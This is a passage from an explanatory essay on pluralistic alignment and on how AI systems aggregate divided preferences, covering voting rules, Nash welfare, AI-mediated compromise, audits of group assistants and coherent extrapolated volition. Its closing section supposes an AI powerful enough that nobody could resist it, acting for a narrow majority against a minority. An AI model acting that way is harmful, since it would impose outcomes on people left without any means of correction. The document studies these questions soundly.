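| Overton | Presents every reasonable answer in one response | Explains both A and B | False balance between strong and weak positions |
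| Steerable | Adopts the perspective a user asks for | Gives A or B on request | Stereotyped versions of a group's views, or requests for hateful ones |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Gives A in 52% of replies | Common but harmful answers, and unwanted randomness |

The first form is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or a significant part of the population would agree with it. A view that 48% of people hold easily meets the second criterion, although a developer may add other restrictions, such as safety rules.

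### Presenting both views

Current models often leave out views that people hold. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,208 people in the US, who each gave their opinions on three of 60 contested questions and voted on what others had written. The researchers used the votes to sort people into opinion groups. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight models represented their own perspective. An answer counted as covering a group's view if the group rated it at least 4 on average.

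On average, the models covered 39% of the views on a question. All eight models' answers together would have covered 69%. This measure gives a small group the same weight as a large one. When the researchers weighted groups by size, the average was 48%. Satisfying only the largest group on each question would have scored 52%. They suggest that large groups are harder to satisfy because their members' ratings vary more.

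A model can also look neutral while omitting a minority's view. On the 15 questions that the benchmark shares with an earlier study of political slant, models that people had judged more neutral tended to cover fewer views. The correlation (−0.41) is weak evidence because it comes from only seven models, but a plausible explanation is that people see bland centrist answers as neutral because they offend nobody, even though few people hold the views in them.

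*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities* (2026) reports that models mentioned 86% of the relevant values in clinical cases. But mentioning a value is easier than describing it so that the people who hold it feel represented. An auditor should therefore ask some of the 480 B supporters whether they feel represented by the answer, instead of checking whether it mentions B.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief. Supporters of A who have told a chatbot what they think may therefore be the least likely to read the case for B.

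A model can be trained to give several perspectives in a single answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does this with one small model, whereas an earlier system needed several models and another to merge their output. Ordinary training may already do some of this. According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, variety drops after training partly because answers become longer and include several views. A count of how often a chatbot's sampled replies give A or B therefore needs a third category for replies that give both.

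### Letting users choose

For matters of taste, a setting that users can change usually works better than a balanced answer. Suppose 520 of 1,000 people prefer A and 480 prefer B. If everyone gets A, 520 people get what they prefer. If A is only the default and a third of B's supporters switch, that number rises to 680, and it would reach 1,000 if all of them switched.

This works only if the model can still give B when someone asks. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, trained models on everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as an individualist one and a collectivist one. They trained each copy of a model to favour one side. The models soon chose that side by default on nearly all new questions, including those on topics absent from the training. The models also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to. By the end of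 training, one of them, Llama-3.1, could hardly ever follow both an instruction to take one side and an instruction to take the other.

The models had stopped recognising which answer matched the view in the instruction, and most of their failures did not look like refusals. Brief training on that recognition task raised both recognition and compliance with the instruction from near zero to over 90%, while largely preserving the default. The two tasks used similar wording, which may account for part of the recovery. When the models wrote answers in their own words, their ability to argue the other side lasted longer but eventually declined too.

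A developer who keeps only the majority's choice could accidentally create one-sided training data like the researchers'. If the same 52% prevail on every question about a value, the dataset will contain only their side. The researchers do not claim that their one-sided training represents real products, which learn many values at once.

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) found a milder loss in released models. They tested how well models adapt to examples, such as one person's previous survey answers, before and after the usual training as an assistant. Accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose in 7. A developer who offers a B setting should test it after every round of training, because the setting could stop working while its label stays in place.

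### Matching the population's shares

If 52% of users prefer response A and 48% prefer B, a model that gives the responses in those proportions satisfies slightly fewer users than one that always gives A. When the model doesn't know what each user wants, the chance that a user gets their preferred response is 0.52 × 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.48, or 50.08%, compared with 52% if it always gives A. Proportional replies do let B's supporters sometimes get the response they prefer, and everyone sees both responses. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) recommend this approach mainly for simulating a population, for example to pilot a survey.

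Ordinary training makes such shares harder to obtain. In the 2025 study, on every task, models trained as assistants matched the distribution of human answers less well than their base models did. The study's method trains a base model on many people's answers to the same question, or one person's answers to different questions. It computes the loss only on the answers, which rewards the model for predicting how they are spread. In 21 comparisons on new data, the resulting models matched the distribution better than the base models in 10, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. They were generally worse than ordinary assistants at standard tasks.

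Dierking and colleagues add a target to the usual training objective instead. The developer sets the share of replies that should express each view, and a penalty grows as the model moves away from it. For two views, their theorem gives

A's odds = (A's odds after ordinary training)^(1 − w) × (target odds)^w

where w runs from 0 (no pull towards the target) to 1 (an exact match). With the optimisation strength β at 50, ordinary training on a 52 to 48 split gives A odds of about 55 to 1. With a target of 52 to 48, A's share falls from 98% to 89% at w = 0.5 and to 62% at w = 0.9. The mix of responses within each view stays as it was, so training can still improve how well the model argues for B. In a preliminary test with two settings, the method moved the model closer to its target on one value while training it to favour one side of another.

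The practical version measures shares across all the questions that involve a value. Otherwise a model would have to give different answers when someone repeated a question. One flaw in pooling is that a model could still reach a 52 to 48 split by giving A on every question about work and B on every question about family.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example of a model that matches the overall preference exactly but is wrong for every group. Two equally large groups choose A 80% and 20% of the time. The model gives the first group A 20% of the time and the second 80%, which still produces the correct total of 50%. Developers should compare shares within groups where the samples are large enough to estimate them.

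Keeping disagreement in the data doesn't have to make a model less safe. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating. Keeping every rating also supplies more training examples, but averaging the ratings worked nearly as well, so the number of examples probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The result is about toxicity, as scored by another AI model, and doesn't show that the trained models represented minorities better.

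### Random ballot

Random ballot picks one person at random and follows that person's preference. Social choice theorists also call it random dictatorship, although nobody knows in advance who will decide. With 520 supporters out of 1,000, A has a 52% chance of winning. A maximal lottery, by contrast, would always choose A.

Nobody gains by lying or exaggerating in the lottery, because a ballot matters only if the system draws it, and then the voter gets exactly what they asked for. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this for AI models when each person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features. They also show that one fixed set of model parameters can reproduce the lottery's average effect on everyone's welfare, so a developer doesn't have to actually draw a ballot.

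Random ballot does not account for how much people gain. In the running example, where A's supporters gain 1 unit each and B's gain 3, the expected total is 0.52 × 520 + 0.48 × 1,440, or about 962 units. That is more than the 520 from always choosing A, but much less than the 1,440 from always choosing B. The advantage of random ballot is clearer over a series of decisions, because if the same 480 people always vote together, they can expect to win about 48 draws in 100, instead of losing every decision under majority rule.

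### Estimating the shares from comparisons

To match first choices, a developer needs to know how many people rank each response first. Pairwise data may not contain that information, because different populations can produce the same head-to-head results. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a method that gets as close as it can. They want it to satisfy four axioms:

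1. Monotonicity. Moving a response up in people's rankings never lowers its probability.
2. Pareto efficiency. If everyone prefers one response to another, the policy favours it too.
3. Population-proportional alignment. Each response's probability is at least a fraction α of the share of people who rank it first. If α is 1, the match is exact.
4. Population-bounded manipulability. A group that misreports its preferences cannot push its favourite's probability above a limit that depends on the group's size.

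Borda-style training and Nash learning both fail the third and fourth axioms. Random ballot satisfies all four but needs people's first choices.

The method uses each response's worst head-to-head result to set a ceiling on the share of people who could rank it first. Suppose 48% of people prefer C to A, and C does better against everything else. Anyone who ranks C first must prefer it to A, so C's ceiling is 48%. The policy gives each response a probability equal to its ceiling divided by the sum of all the ceilings. With two responses at 52% and 48%, the ceilings add up to 1, so the probabilities are exactly 52% and 48%.

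The method also handles the earlier example in which 52% rank A over C over B and 48% rank C over B over A. A's ceiling is 52%, C's is 48%, and B's is zero because nobody prefers B to C. The policy gives A 52% and C 48%, whereas Borda-style training gave C nearly everything.

Near-duplicates of equal quality are a more serious problem than clumsy ones. Suppose C has two wordings, and each person is equally likely to prefer either. Each wording has a ceiling of 48%, because 48% prefer it to A and 50% prefer it to the other wording. With A's 52%, the ceilings add up to 148%, so A gets only 35% of replies and the minority's answer gets 65%. A developer should merge paraphrases before using this method on a close vote.

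Kim and colleagues prove that no method based only on pairwise comparisons can guarantee an α above 2 divided by the number of responses, or 0.2 for ten responses. Their limit on manipulation is also loose in the worst case, since a group with 48% of the population might raise its favourite's probability to 74% by lying, though it gains nothing by lying when there are only two responses.

A developer can move gradually back towards majority rule by multiplying each ceiling u by e^(cu) and increasing c. For a 52 to 48 split in A's favour, A's share is 52% at c = 0, 62% at c = 10 and 98% at c = 100. No value of c can both guarantee that the majority's favourite is chosen and give the minority's favourite a chance.

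The researchers first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The standard method's recommendation beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons, and Nash learning's did so in 77%, but both methods gave no chance to some films that people had ranked first. The new method's recommendation won only 60% of comparisons, but every film got at least 49% of the probability that its first-choice support warranted.

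Results for language models were weaker. The team trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the preferences of 1,000 simulated people among ten colours. Its answers beat the original model's 62% of the time, against 86% for direct preference optimisation, and the worst-treated colour still got only 9% of its due share. On a more realistic dataset about writing style, with preferences supplied by an AI model, that figure was 50%, compared with 38% for the usual method, and the win rate barely fell. The arithmetic for two responses is sound, but nobody has yet shown that the method gives real users of a large chatbot anything near a 52 to 48 split.

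### When a draw is the wrong answer

Users may reasonably object to a chatbot that answers the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday. Two colleagues who ask how to handle a complaint could receive opposite advice for no explicable reason. Drawing once for each user keeps the behaviour consistent, but a user who prefers B but draws A will then always get A. A system that can store a draw for each user can usually store the user's preference instead, which is better.

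A lottery also gives every option on the list a chance. If 2% of people want the chatbot to insult its users, random ballot will produce an insult in one reply out of 50. The designer needs to remove unacceptable options before the draw, using some other rule to decide which ones those are. Sorensen and colleagues make a similar suggestion for models that copy a population's opinions. Even a small chance may be too much for an irreversible action, since a later draw cannot make up for the first.

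Sometimes both sides would do better with a compromise than with a random draw. Suppose each person gains 1 unit from their favourite response and nothing from the other. A draw is worth 0.52 on average to each A supporter and 0.48 to each B supporter. A third response worth 0.6 to everyone is better for both groups, but random ballot will never choose it because nobody ranks it first. A designer who has found such a response should use it.

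### One outcome for everyone

When there can be only one outcome, total benefit may not settle the choice. Halpern and colleagues describe two options with the same total benefit, one worth 2 units to everyone and the other worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest.

Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. For one person from each half, the even option gives 2 × 2 = 4 and the uneven one gives 3 × 1 = 3, so the even option wins. Multiplication favours equality because the same gain increases the product by a larger factor when it goes to someone who has less. Raising a person's utility from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising it from 2 to 3 multiplies the product by 1.5.

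The difference becomes decisive when the majority is narrow. Suppose the uneven option gives 3 units to 520 people and 1 unit to 480.

| | Votes | Total utility | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven option | 520 | 2,040 | 1.77 |
| Even option | 480 | 2,000 | 2.00 |

(The geometric mean is the thousandth root of the product, so it ranks options in the same order as the product does.) The uneven option wins under both majority vote and total utility, while the compromise wins under Nash welfare and would still win if it were worth only 1.8 to each person.

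Nash welfare has another attraction. If one person's utilities all triple, every option's product triples too and the ranking stays the same, so nobody has to decide whether that person really cares more than a neighbour. This also means that it ignores the difference between supporters who gain 1 unit and supporters who gain 3. Suppose a system may choose A with probability p and B otherwise. In the running example the product is

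p^520 × (3(1 − p))^480

The 3s multiply every possible value of the product by the same amount, so they don't affect which p is best. The product is largest when 520/p = 480/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.52. When people care only about their own favourite of two options, maximising Nash welfare gives the same odds as random ballot.

The designer still has to decide what counts as zero. If everyone already had 20 units from other parts of their lives and the designer counted those too, the uneven option would win by 22.02 to 22. The usual choice is to measure gains from what would happen without an agreement, but the two sides may disagree about what would happen.

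A simpler protection is to maximise total benefit while limiting how badly anyone can do. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to build such limits into a model, for individuals or for groups. A guarantee of at least 1.5 units for everyone would rule out the uneven option here. Unlike a product, this guarantee is easy to explain to the people it protects.

### Searching for an option nobody proposed

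The options being considered may not include a compromise. Language models can easily write new options, so researchers have tried using them to look for a compromise.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the leading statements. Members then criticise a draft, and the language model uses their criticisms to write new statements.

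The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Participants discussed subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage, and preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Successful statements incorporated dissenting views while respecting the majority's position, so the criticism stage gave the minority some influence over the text. That influence is limited because the system aims for high approval. In a group of five that splits 3 to 2, a draft can please most people by conceding little to the other two.

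People can also approve the same statement without agreeing on what to do. Both sides of the Brexit debate could endorse a paragraph about prosperity and fair treatment and still disagree about whether to leave. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experimental findings but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. People who argue face to face may learn to trust one another, which is less likely if they send their criticisms to a machine.

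Generative social choice, which Sara Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces a set of statements instead of one. In a set of five, each statement should represent a fifth of the participants. The procedure uses a language model to find a statement that a fifth of the participants would all rate highly, assigns it to them, and repeats the process with the rest. In a trial about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt mostly or perfectly represented by the five statements.

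With 1,000 people, each of the five statements represents 200. If A's 520 supporters all think alike, and so do B's 480, the first four statements will represent 400 people on each side, with two statements for each. The fifth has to represent the remaining 120 A supporters and 80 B supporters, so it may well be a compromise. The set therefore has to include the minority's view, which a single popular statement could leave out. If only one statement is allowed, the same procedure is meant to satisfy the least satisfied person, so it would choose the option that gives everyone 2.

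Evaluations should check who a new statement leaves out. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) scores AI-written compromises by the share of factions that feel represented, whatever their size. In its example, a statement satisfies factions of five and four people but not two factions of two. It scores 0.5 because it satisfies two of the four factions, although they include nine of the 13 people.

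A 2026 MIT thesis, *Beyond Majority*, looks for wordings of public policies that different groups could accept. A language model rewrites a proposal within limits meant to preserve its purpose, and simulated respondents, based on survey data, indicate how each group might react. The chosen rewrite raised agreement among the simulated respondents, but they had predicted reactions to the original poorly. In a separate survey of real people, 58.1% agreed with a rewritten proposition, but no comparison group was asked about the original wording at the same time, so the figure doesn't show that rewriting helped. *Beyond Majority* sensibly treats the simulation only as a way to screen ideas.

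The thesis also examines when a majority among AI answers should lose. Each group of similar answers keeps some of its votes, depending on how certain it is, and passes the rest to groups with similar reasoning. Suppose 52 of 100 answers favour A but are uncertain. If they pass three votes to B, B wins by 51 to 49. In two studies, this method gave mixed results when only one option was correct, and improved scores by 1.9 to 6.3 points on one test where several options could be correct. It would be a mistake to treat people's votes this way, because an uncertain voter has not agreed to give their vote to someone with similar reasoning.

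The evidence for all these systems is still thin. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* reports relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation. Before relying on a machine-written compromise, a designer should show it to the original 1,000 people alongside A and B and ask which of the three they could accept.

### Compromises to refuse

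A compromise can be acceptable to everyone because it has little substance. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want blunt criticism of their drafts and half want encouragement. Feedback that is mild about everything may offend no one but also fail to improve anyone's writing. If people can use different settings, the system does not need to give them all the same mild feedback.

Splitting the difference also rewards exaggeration, as averaging did with the self-driving cars. If A's supporters want a bluntness of 8 out of 10 and B's want 2, B's supporters can move the midpoint from 5 to 4 by claiming to want 0. A system that searches for common ground needs protection against this, such as asking people which options they would accept instead of averaging their stated positions.

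Other demands deserve no concession. If 48% of a club's members want its shared assistant to ignore requests from immigrants, answering half of those requests is not a fair compromise. Nash welfare would give the demand weight because the people making it would gain something from it, and a statement written to maximise approval might phrase it politely. When 48% of people believe something false about a vaccine, the accurate answer isn't halfway between their view and that of the other 52%. Options that violate rights or contradict facts have to be excluded before anyone looks for a compromise.

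## Deciding who picks the rule and auditing the system

A designer who knows how many people want each option and how much each person would gain still has to choose a rule. In the running example, A wins a majority vote by 520 to 480, B provides more total benefit by 1,440 units to 520, and a random ballot could select either. All three rules are defensible, and the preferences alone don't determine which to use.

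Two people are enough to produce the same problem. In one case from the August 2026 audit by Du, they rated five options from 0 to 10:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option 3 has the highest total. Option 4 wins under least misery, a rule that picks the option whose lowest rating is highest.

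### What models do when nobody assigns the choice

Du built 2,000 two-person profiles, half with random ratings and half with real film ratings from the MovieLens website. In 1,200 of them, the highest-total and least-misery rules picked different options. Du tested three models on every profile with three different prompts, for a total of 18,000 responses. The first prompt asked only for a joint recommendation. The second told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different choices. The third let the model choose an approach and asked it to explain the choice briefly.

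These are the results for the 1,200 profiles on which the rules disagreed:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommended an option** | | | |
| Nobody said who chooses the rule | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Users kept the choice | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Users delegated the choice | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Picked the highest total, when recommending** | | | |
| Nobody said, random ratings | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
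| Nobody said, film ratings | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Delegated, random ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Delegated, film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

The first row matters most because people seldom tell an assistant who should choose the rule. The near-zero rates in the second row are less impressive than they look because the prompt told the models to consult the user. Still, the models did this helpfully, almost always explaining what each approach would pick before asking which to use. When both people had the same favourite, so there was nothing to ask, the models recommended it 83% to 100% of the time under the same instruction.

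When Du named the rule, the models picked the correct option in all 1,500 trials, so the differences between them do not come from an inability to apply the rules. But when Du repeated an identical prompt without naming a rule, the recommendation changed in 8% of cases for GPT, 20% for Claude and 10% for Qwen. Users who let a model choose the rule therefore can't count on getting the same rule next time.

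Du's audit shows that models choose a rule without being asked. It doesn't show how they treat a 52 to 48 split, because each profile has only two people, who disagree, so there is no majority. An auditor could find out by extending the design to groups of 50 who split 26 to 24, with ratings that give the highest total to the option that loses the vote.

### Letting a model pick the rule for each group

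People may still like the results when a model picks the rule. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) trained a small open model to predict how people would rate a group recommendation. For each group, their software applied six rules to the members' ratings and kept the recommendation with the best predicted scores. They then had 284 people judge restaurant recommendations for fictional groups of five. Each participant saw either the recommendations from one rule or those the model had picked, and rated them from −3 to 3.

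| Rule | Fairness | Satisfaction | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by the model for each group | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Members take turns choosing | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Highest total | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Most ratings above a cut-off | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Highest single rating | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

In groups where four members had similar tastes and one did not, the model chose only the highest-total rule or the turn-taking rule. Participants rated the resulting recommendations higher for satisfaction and consensus than those from the majority rule.

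This is weak evidence against following a majority. The rule had no statistically significant overall effect on perceived fairness, and the participants were outsiders who would never eat at the restaurants. They also saw each rule's fourth choice, because the scenario assumed that the group had already visited the top three. Four against one is not a narrow majority either. The groups with two opposing camps are closer to one, but the model picked a different rule for each of those four groups, including majority for one, which gives a designer little guidance on which rule to use.

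### Who could choose

Developers currently choose the rule, sometimes without noticing. They have the expertise to see, for example, that reducing labels to majority votes discards the margin, and customers and courts can hold them responsible. But Bachmann and colleagues object that a few people are making decisions that affect everyone. Developers can also wait until the votes are counted and then pick the rule that suits them.

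A small group of users should choose its own rule. Nine friends picking a restaurant can quickly decide whether they want the most popular one or the one that nobody hates. Millions of chatbot users can't talk it over like that, and many would judge a rule by whether it helped them win. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants a conference to choose its best paper by plurality vote, but would accept any rule that made their own paper the winner.

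A representative assembly can choose the rule on behalf of a large population. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council, advised by experts, decide how much weight each stakeholder group gets. For numerical thresholds, such as how much support a change should need, they recommend procedures based on the median, which limit how much one member can gain by exaggerating.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that anyone who defends public choice by its results must show that it leads to better decisions than expert choice, and that experts could not get the same benefits another way. Kazeev and Phan add that a legitimate process can produce bad norms; for example, majorities have endorsed discrimination. These are good reasons to limit what an assembly may decide, but they don't rebut the view that those affected have a right to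 take part whatever the results.

The model is the weakest candidate to pick the rule, at least a lasting one, because its choice can change with the next run or version. It is well suited to showing people what each rule would do. For a dinner, the group should then pick the rule, or delegate the choice if nobody minds. Before anyone collects votes on a default that affects millions of people, an assembly should choose from rules that developers have shown to be workable. Wu and Bodhwani similarly say that in high-stakes settings the rule may need participatory or institutional justification as well as good predictive performance.

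### Voting on the voting rule

An assembly that votes on which rule to use needs another rule for that vote, and so on without end. Using a formula to choose the rule might seem to avoid this. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the voters at random into two groups, applying each candidate rule to both, and using the rule whose two results differ least. If everyone agrees to this method in advance, a powerful actor can't switch rules for its own benefit.

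The formula helps little with a narrow majority. When 1,000 people divide 520 to 480, majority rule gives opposite answers in the two groups in about one split in five. A rule that keeps B unless 60% want A would give the same answer in virtually every split, so it would easily score higher. Berker and colleagues avoid this by allowing only rules that treat all options alike. That is reasonable, but whoever writes the list of candidate rules has then made the important choice.

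Once people know which side they are on, a vote on the rule can't change the outcome. Suppose a simple majority is enough, 520 of 1,000 people want A, and B's supporters propose raising the bar to 55%. A's supporters vote the proposal down. If the bar is already 55%, A's supporters are too few to lower it. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) therefore studies people who know only how likely they are to want a change, and who prefer the rule that gives them the best chance of getting their way. A rule is self-stable if no alternative could get enough votes under that rule to replace it.

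If everyone is equally likely to want a change, simple majority is self-stable, and it is the only self-stable threshold when the number of voters is odd. This is true even if everyone is very cautious, because each person is still more likely to be on the larger side. When people differ, there may be no self-stable rule. In one example with five people, three want a change to require two votes, one wants it to require three, and one wants it to require four. If the rule requires three votes, the first three lower it to two. The other two then have enough votes to raise it back to three.

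The usual remedy is to make the rule harder to change than ordinary policy. Simple majority is always self-stable if replacing it takes a unanimous vote. In California, by contrast, some school funding measures needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could amend that requirement. In 2000, voters lowered it to 55% with 53.4% of the vote, too small a share to meet either threshold.

Barbera and Jackson consider only rules that treat all voters alike. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, drops that restriction and proves that, under one standard set of assumptions, only a dictatorship survives votes on its own replacement.

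An example with three people shows how this can happen. Each is equally likely to want yes or no on any question, so under majority rule each gets their way 75% of the time. Two of them consider a new rule, under which a yes from either is enough and the third person has no say. Each would still get their way 75% of the time, so they have no reason to object, and together they can pass it. Either one can then pass a rule alone that gives that person all the power. The proof assumes that indifferent people may vote either way and that nobody thinks more than one step ahead.

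Gafni also doubts the remedy, because whoever controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers can make a higher rule ineffective. For example, a developer might promise that only a two-thirds vote of a user assembly can change the aggregation rule. That promise gives users little protection if managers can still replace the annotators, reword the question or strengthen the optimisation without asking the assembly. The two-thirds requirement should cover those decisions too.

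### What to disclose

People can challenge a rule only if they know what it is. Stanford's course slides, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, include a template for recording which value a design decision puts first, which value it sacrifices, who benefits, who is harmed and what reduces the harm. Suppose a chatbot opens its feedback with a draft's faults because 52% of people preferred that. The completed template might say that the decision puts equal votes first and sacrifices total benefit, that it benefits the 52% and harms the other 48%, and that a setting to put strengths first reduces the harm.

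The developer should also publish who chose the rule and when, so that anyone can check that the choice came before the count. Wu and Bodhwani would also have the developer publish any safety limits on the options, who set those limits, and whether they exclude some groups' views more than others. Anonymised individual answers, such as those OpenAI released from its public-input study, are especially useful because outsiders can apply a different rule to them.

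### An audit procedure

An auditor can test the system in five steps, comparing what it does with what the developer says it does.

1. **Log the count.** Record the margin, the sample size, the exact question, how people were recruited, and the rule. A percentage with no sample size is a failure, and so is a rule that the developer adopted after seeing the votes.

2. **Rerun the system at 48%, 50% and 52% support for A.** For a trained chatbot, this is a short version of plotting label splits against replies. For a group assistant, write profiles for 50 people who split 24 to 26, 25 to 25 and 26 to 24, and repeat each prompt at least 20 times. Under majority rule the answer should switch between the first split and the last, and the even split should follow a stated tie-break. An assistant that gives the same answer to all three is ignoring the vote. One that changes its answer when the prompt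 stays the same has no settled rule. If the developer has promised to match the population's shares, the failure is a swing from nearly all B to nearly all A. Bachmann and colleagues suggest a further check, which is to remove one person's preferences and see whether that person gets a better result by staying silent.

3. **Count wins by group over time.** Use only decisions on which the groups wanted different things, because a persistent minority can share in plenty of uncontroversial wins. Bachmann and colleagues describe a proportional standard, under which a group with 30% of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least 30% of decisions. The failure to look for is steady average satisfaction while one group hardly ever wins. Stanford also recommends simulating ten or more rounds, since people whom a system serves badly may stop using it and drop out of the data. If 5% of B's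 remaining supporters leave after each round and nobody else does, ten rounds turn a 52% majority for A into 64%, although nobody has changed their mind.

4. **Test for coordinated reporting.** Ask everyone 20 unrelated questions on which opinion is evenly divided. Two people who answer independently will match on all 20 about once in a million pairs. A sample of 1,000 people contains about 500,000 pairs, so chance should produce no more than one or two matches. Dozens of matching accounts are a warning, but people who sincerely share the same values can also match. It helps to check when the accounts signed up, and whether their answers became more extreme once the developer announced how it would count them. The clearest failure is a majority that disappears when the auditor removes one cluster of accounts.

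5. **Record what would reverse the decision.** With two options this is simple arithmetic. Deleting 41 votes for A, or about 4% of the total, would reverse a 520 to 480 result. Rankings of many options can be far more fragile. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes changed the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Their method estimates which votes matter most, removes them and recalculates the ranking to confirm the change. It took under three minutes on a personal computer with about 50,000 comparisons. It can miss some fragile rankings, so a pass is not proof that a result is safe.

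Here is a record for an invented case. A chatbot currently opens its feedback with a draft's strengths (B), and the developer is considering opening with the faults instead (A).

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Rule | Simple majority sets the default, and a tie keeps B. A user assembly chose this rule on March 2, a week before voting opened. |
| Count | 520 for A and 480 for B, from 1,000 volunteers. The margin is 40 people, or 4 percentage points. |
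| Reruns | With 48%, 50% and 52% of labels for A, the chatbot opened with the faults in 31%, 50% and 69% of replies. |
| Wins by group | People writing in a second language are 30% of users. They won 4 of the last 40 disputes, when a proportional share would be 12. |
| Coordination | 38 votes for A came from accounts that signed up on the same day and matched on all 20 unrelated questions. Without them, A leads by 482 to 480. |
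| What would reverse it | One A supporter changing sides, once those 38 votes are gone, because a tie keeps B. On total benefit, B's supporters caring 0.5% more on average. |
| Decision | Keep B for now. Invite a new random sample and ask again. |

In the reruns, the chatbot fails to follow the assembly's rule. It should open with the strengths in every reply at 48% and 50%, and with the faults in every reply at 52%, but users who have not changed the setting get a mixture. This failure is unrelated to the vote, and the developer can fix it by writing the default into the chatbot's instructions instead of relying on training to produce it.

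The assembly should check how often each group has won, whichever way the new vote goes. If most people writing in a second language want the strengths first, a win for A would be their 37th loss in 41 disputes. The assembly should know that before deciding whether a simple majority is still the right rule for the next question.

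## Applying the steps to an AI that no one could resist

A user assembly can reconsider a chatbot's default because the people who lost can still complain, change the setting, leave or win the next vote. None of these options would restrain an AI powerful enough to act for all of humanity, such as the one that 52% of the world wants to use to cool the planet. The losing side would have only the protections its designers had built in.

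In ordinary politics, much of a minority's protection comes from what the majority would lose by harming it. Suppose 510 of 1,000 people would each gain 0.01 units of benefit from seeing the other 490 harmed, but would each lose 10 units if the 490 fought back. The majority then does better to leave the minority alone whenever the chance of a fight is above 0.01/10, or one in a thousand. An AI that could do the harm without any loss to the majority and prevent any resistance would reduce that chance to zero, so a preference too weak to affect ordinary politics could decide what happens to 490 people.

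### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for what such an AI should do. The AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, had more time to think, were closer to the people they hope to be, and had developed further together. In the paper's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred would ask for B if he knew. Yudkowsky calls this informed wish Fred's volition, and calls working it out extrapolation.

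He defines three ways in which an extrapolated wish can be a poor guide:

- Spread is unpredictability. For example, someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone might refuse a banana if offered one, but complain if nobody offered.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

People's extrapolated wishes are coherent when many of them strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few people strongly object. Yudkowsky writes that coherence "is not a simple question of a majority vote", since a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. He gives no formula, but if the AI multiplied the size of each group by its average strength of feeling, the 10% would prevail only if they cared, on average, more than six times as much as the 60%. If muddle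 halved the majority's weight, caring slightly more than three times as much would be enough.

The AI might not be able to tell which side of a 52 to 48 split was larger. Yudkowsky imagines an approximate extrapolation showing, with 99% confidence, that 78% to 82% of people would agree to something. An equally wide interval around 52% would run from 50% to 54%.

Yudkowsky would require less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards something specific. Ruling out one of 100 possible futures leaves people 99 to choose from later, while steering towards one rules out the other 99, so a mistake in steering is much worse. In his example, there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but a poor reason to fill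 people's lives with cheesecake.

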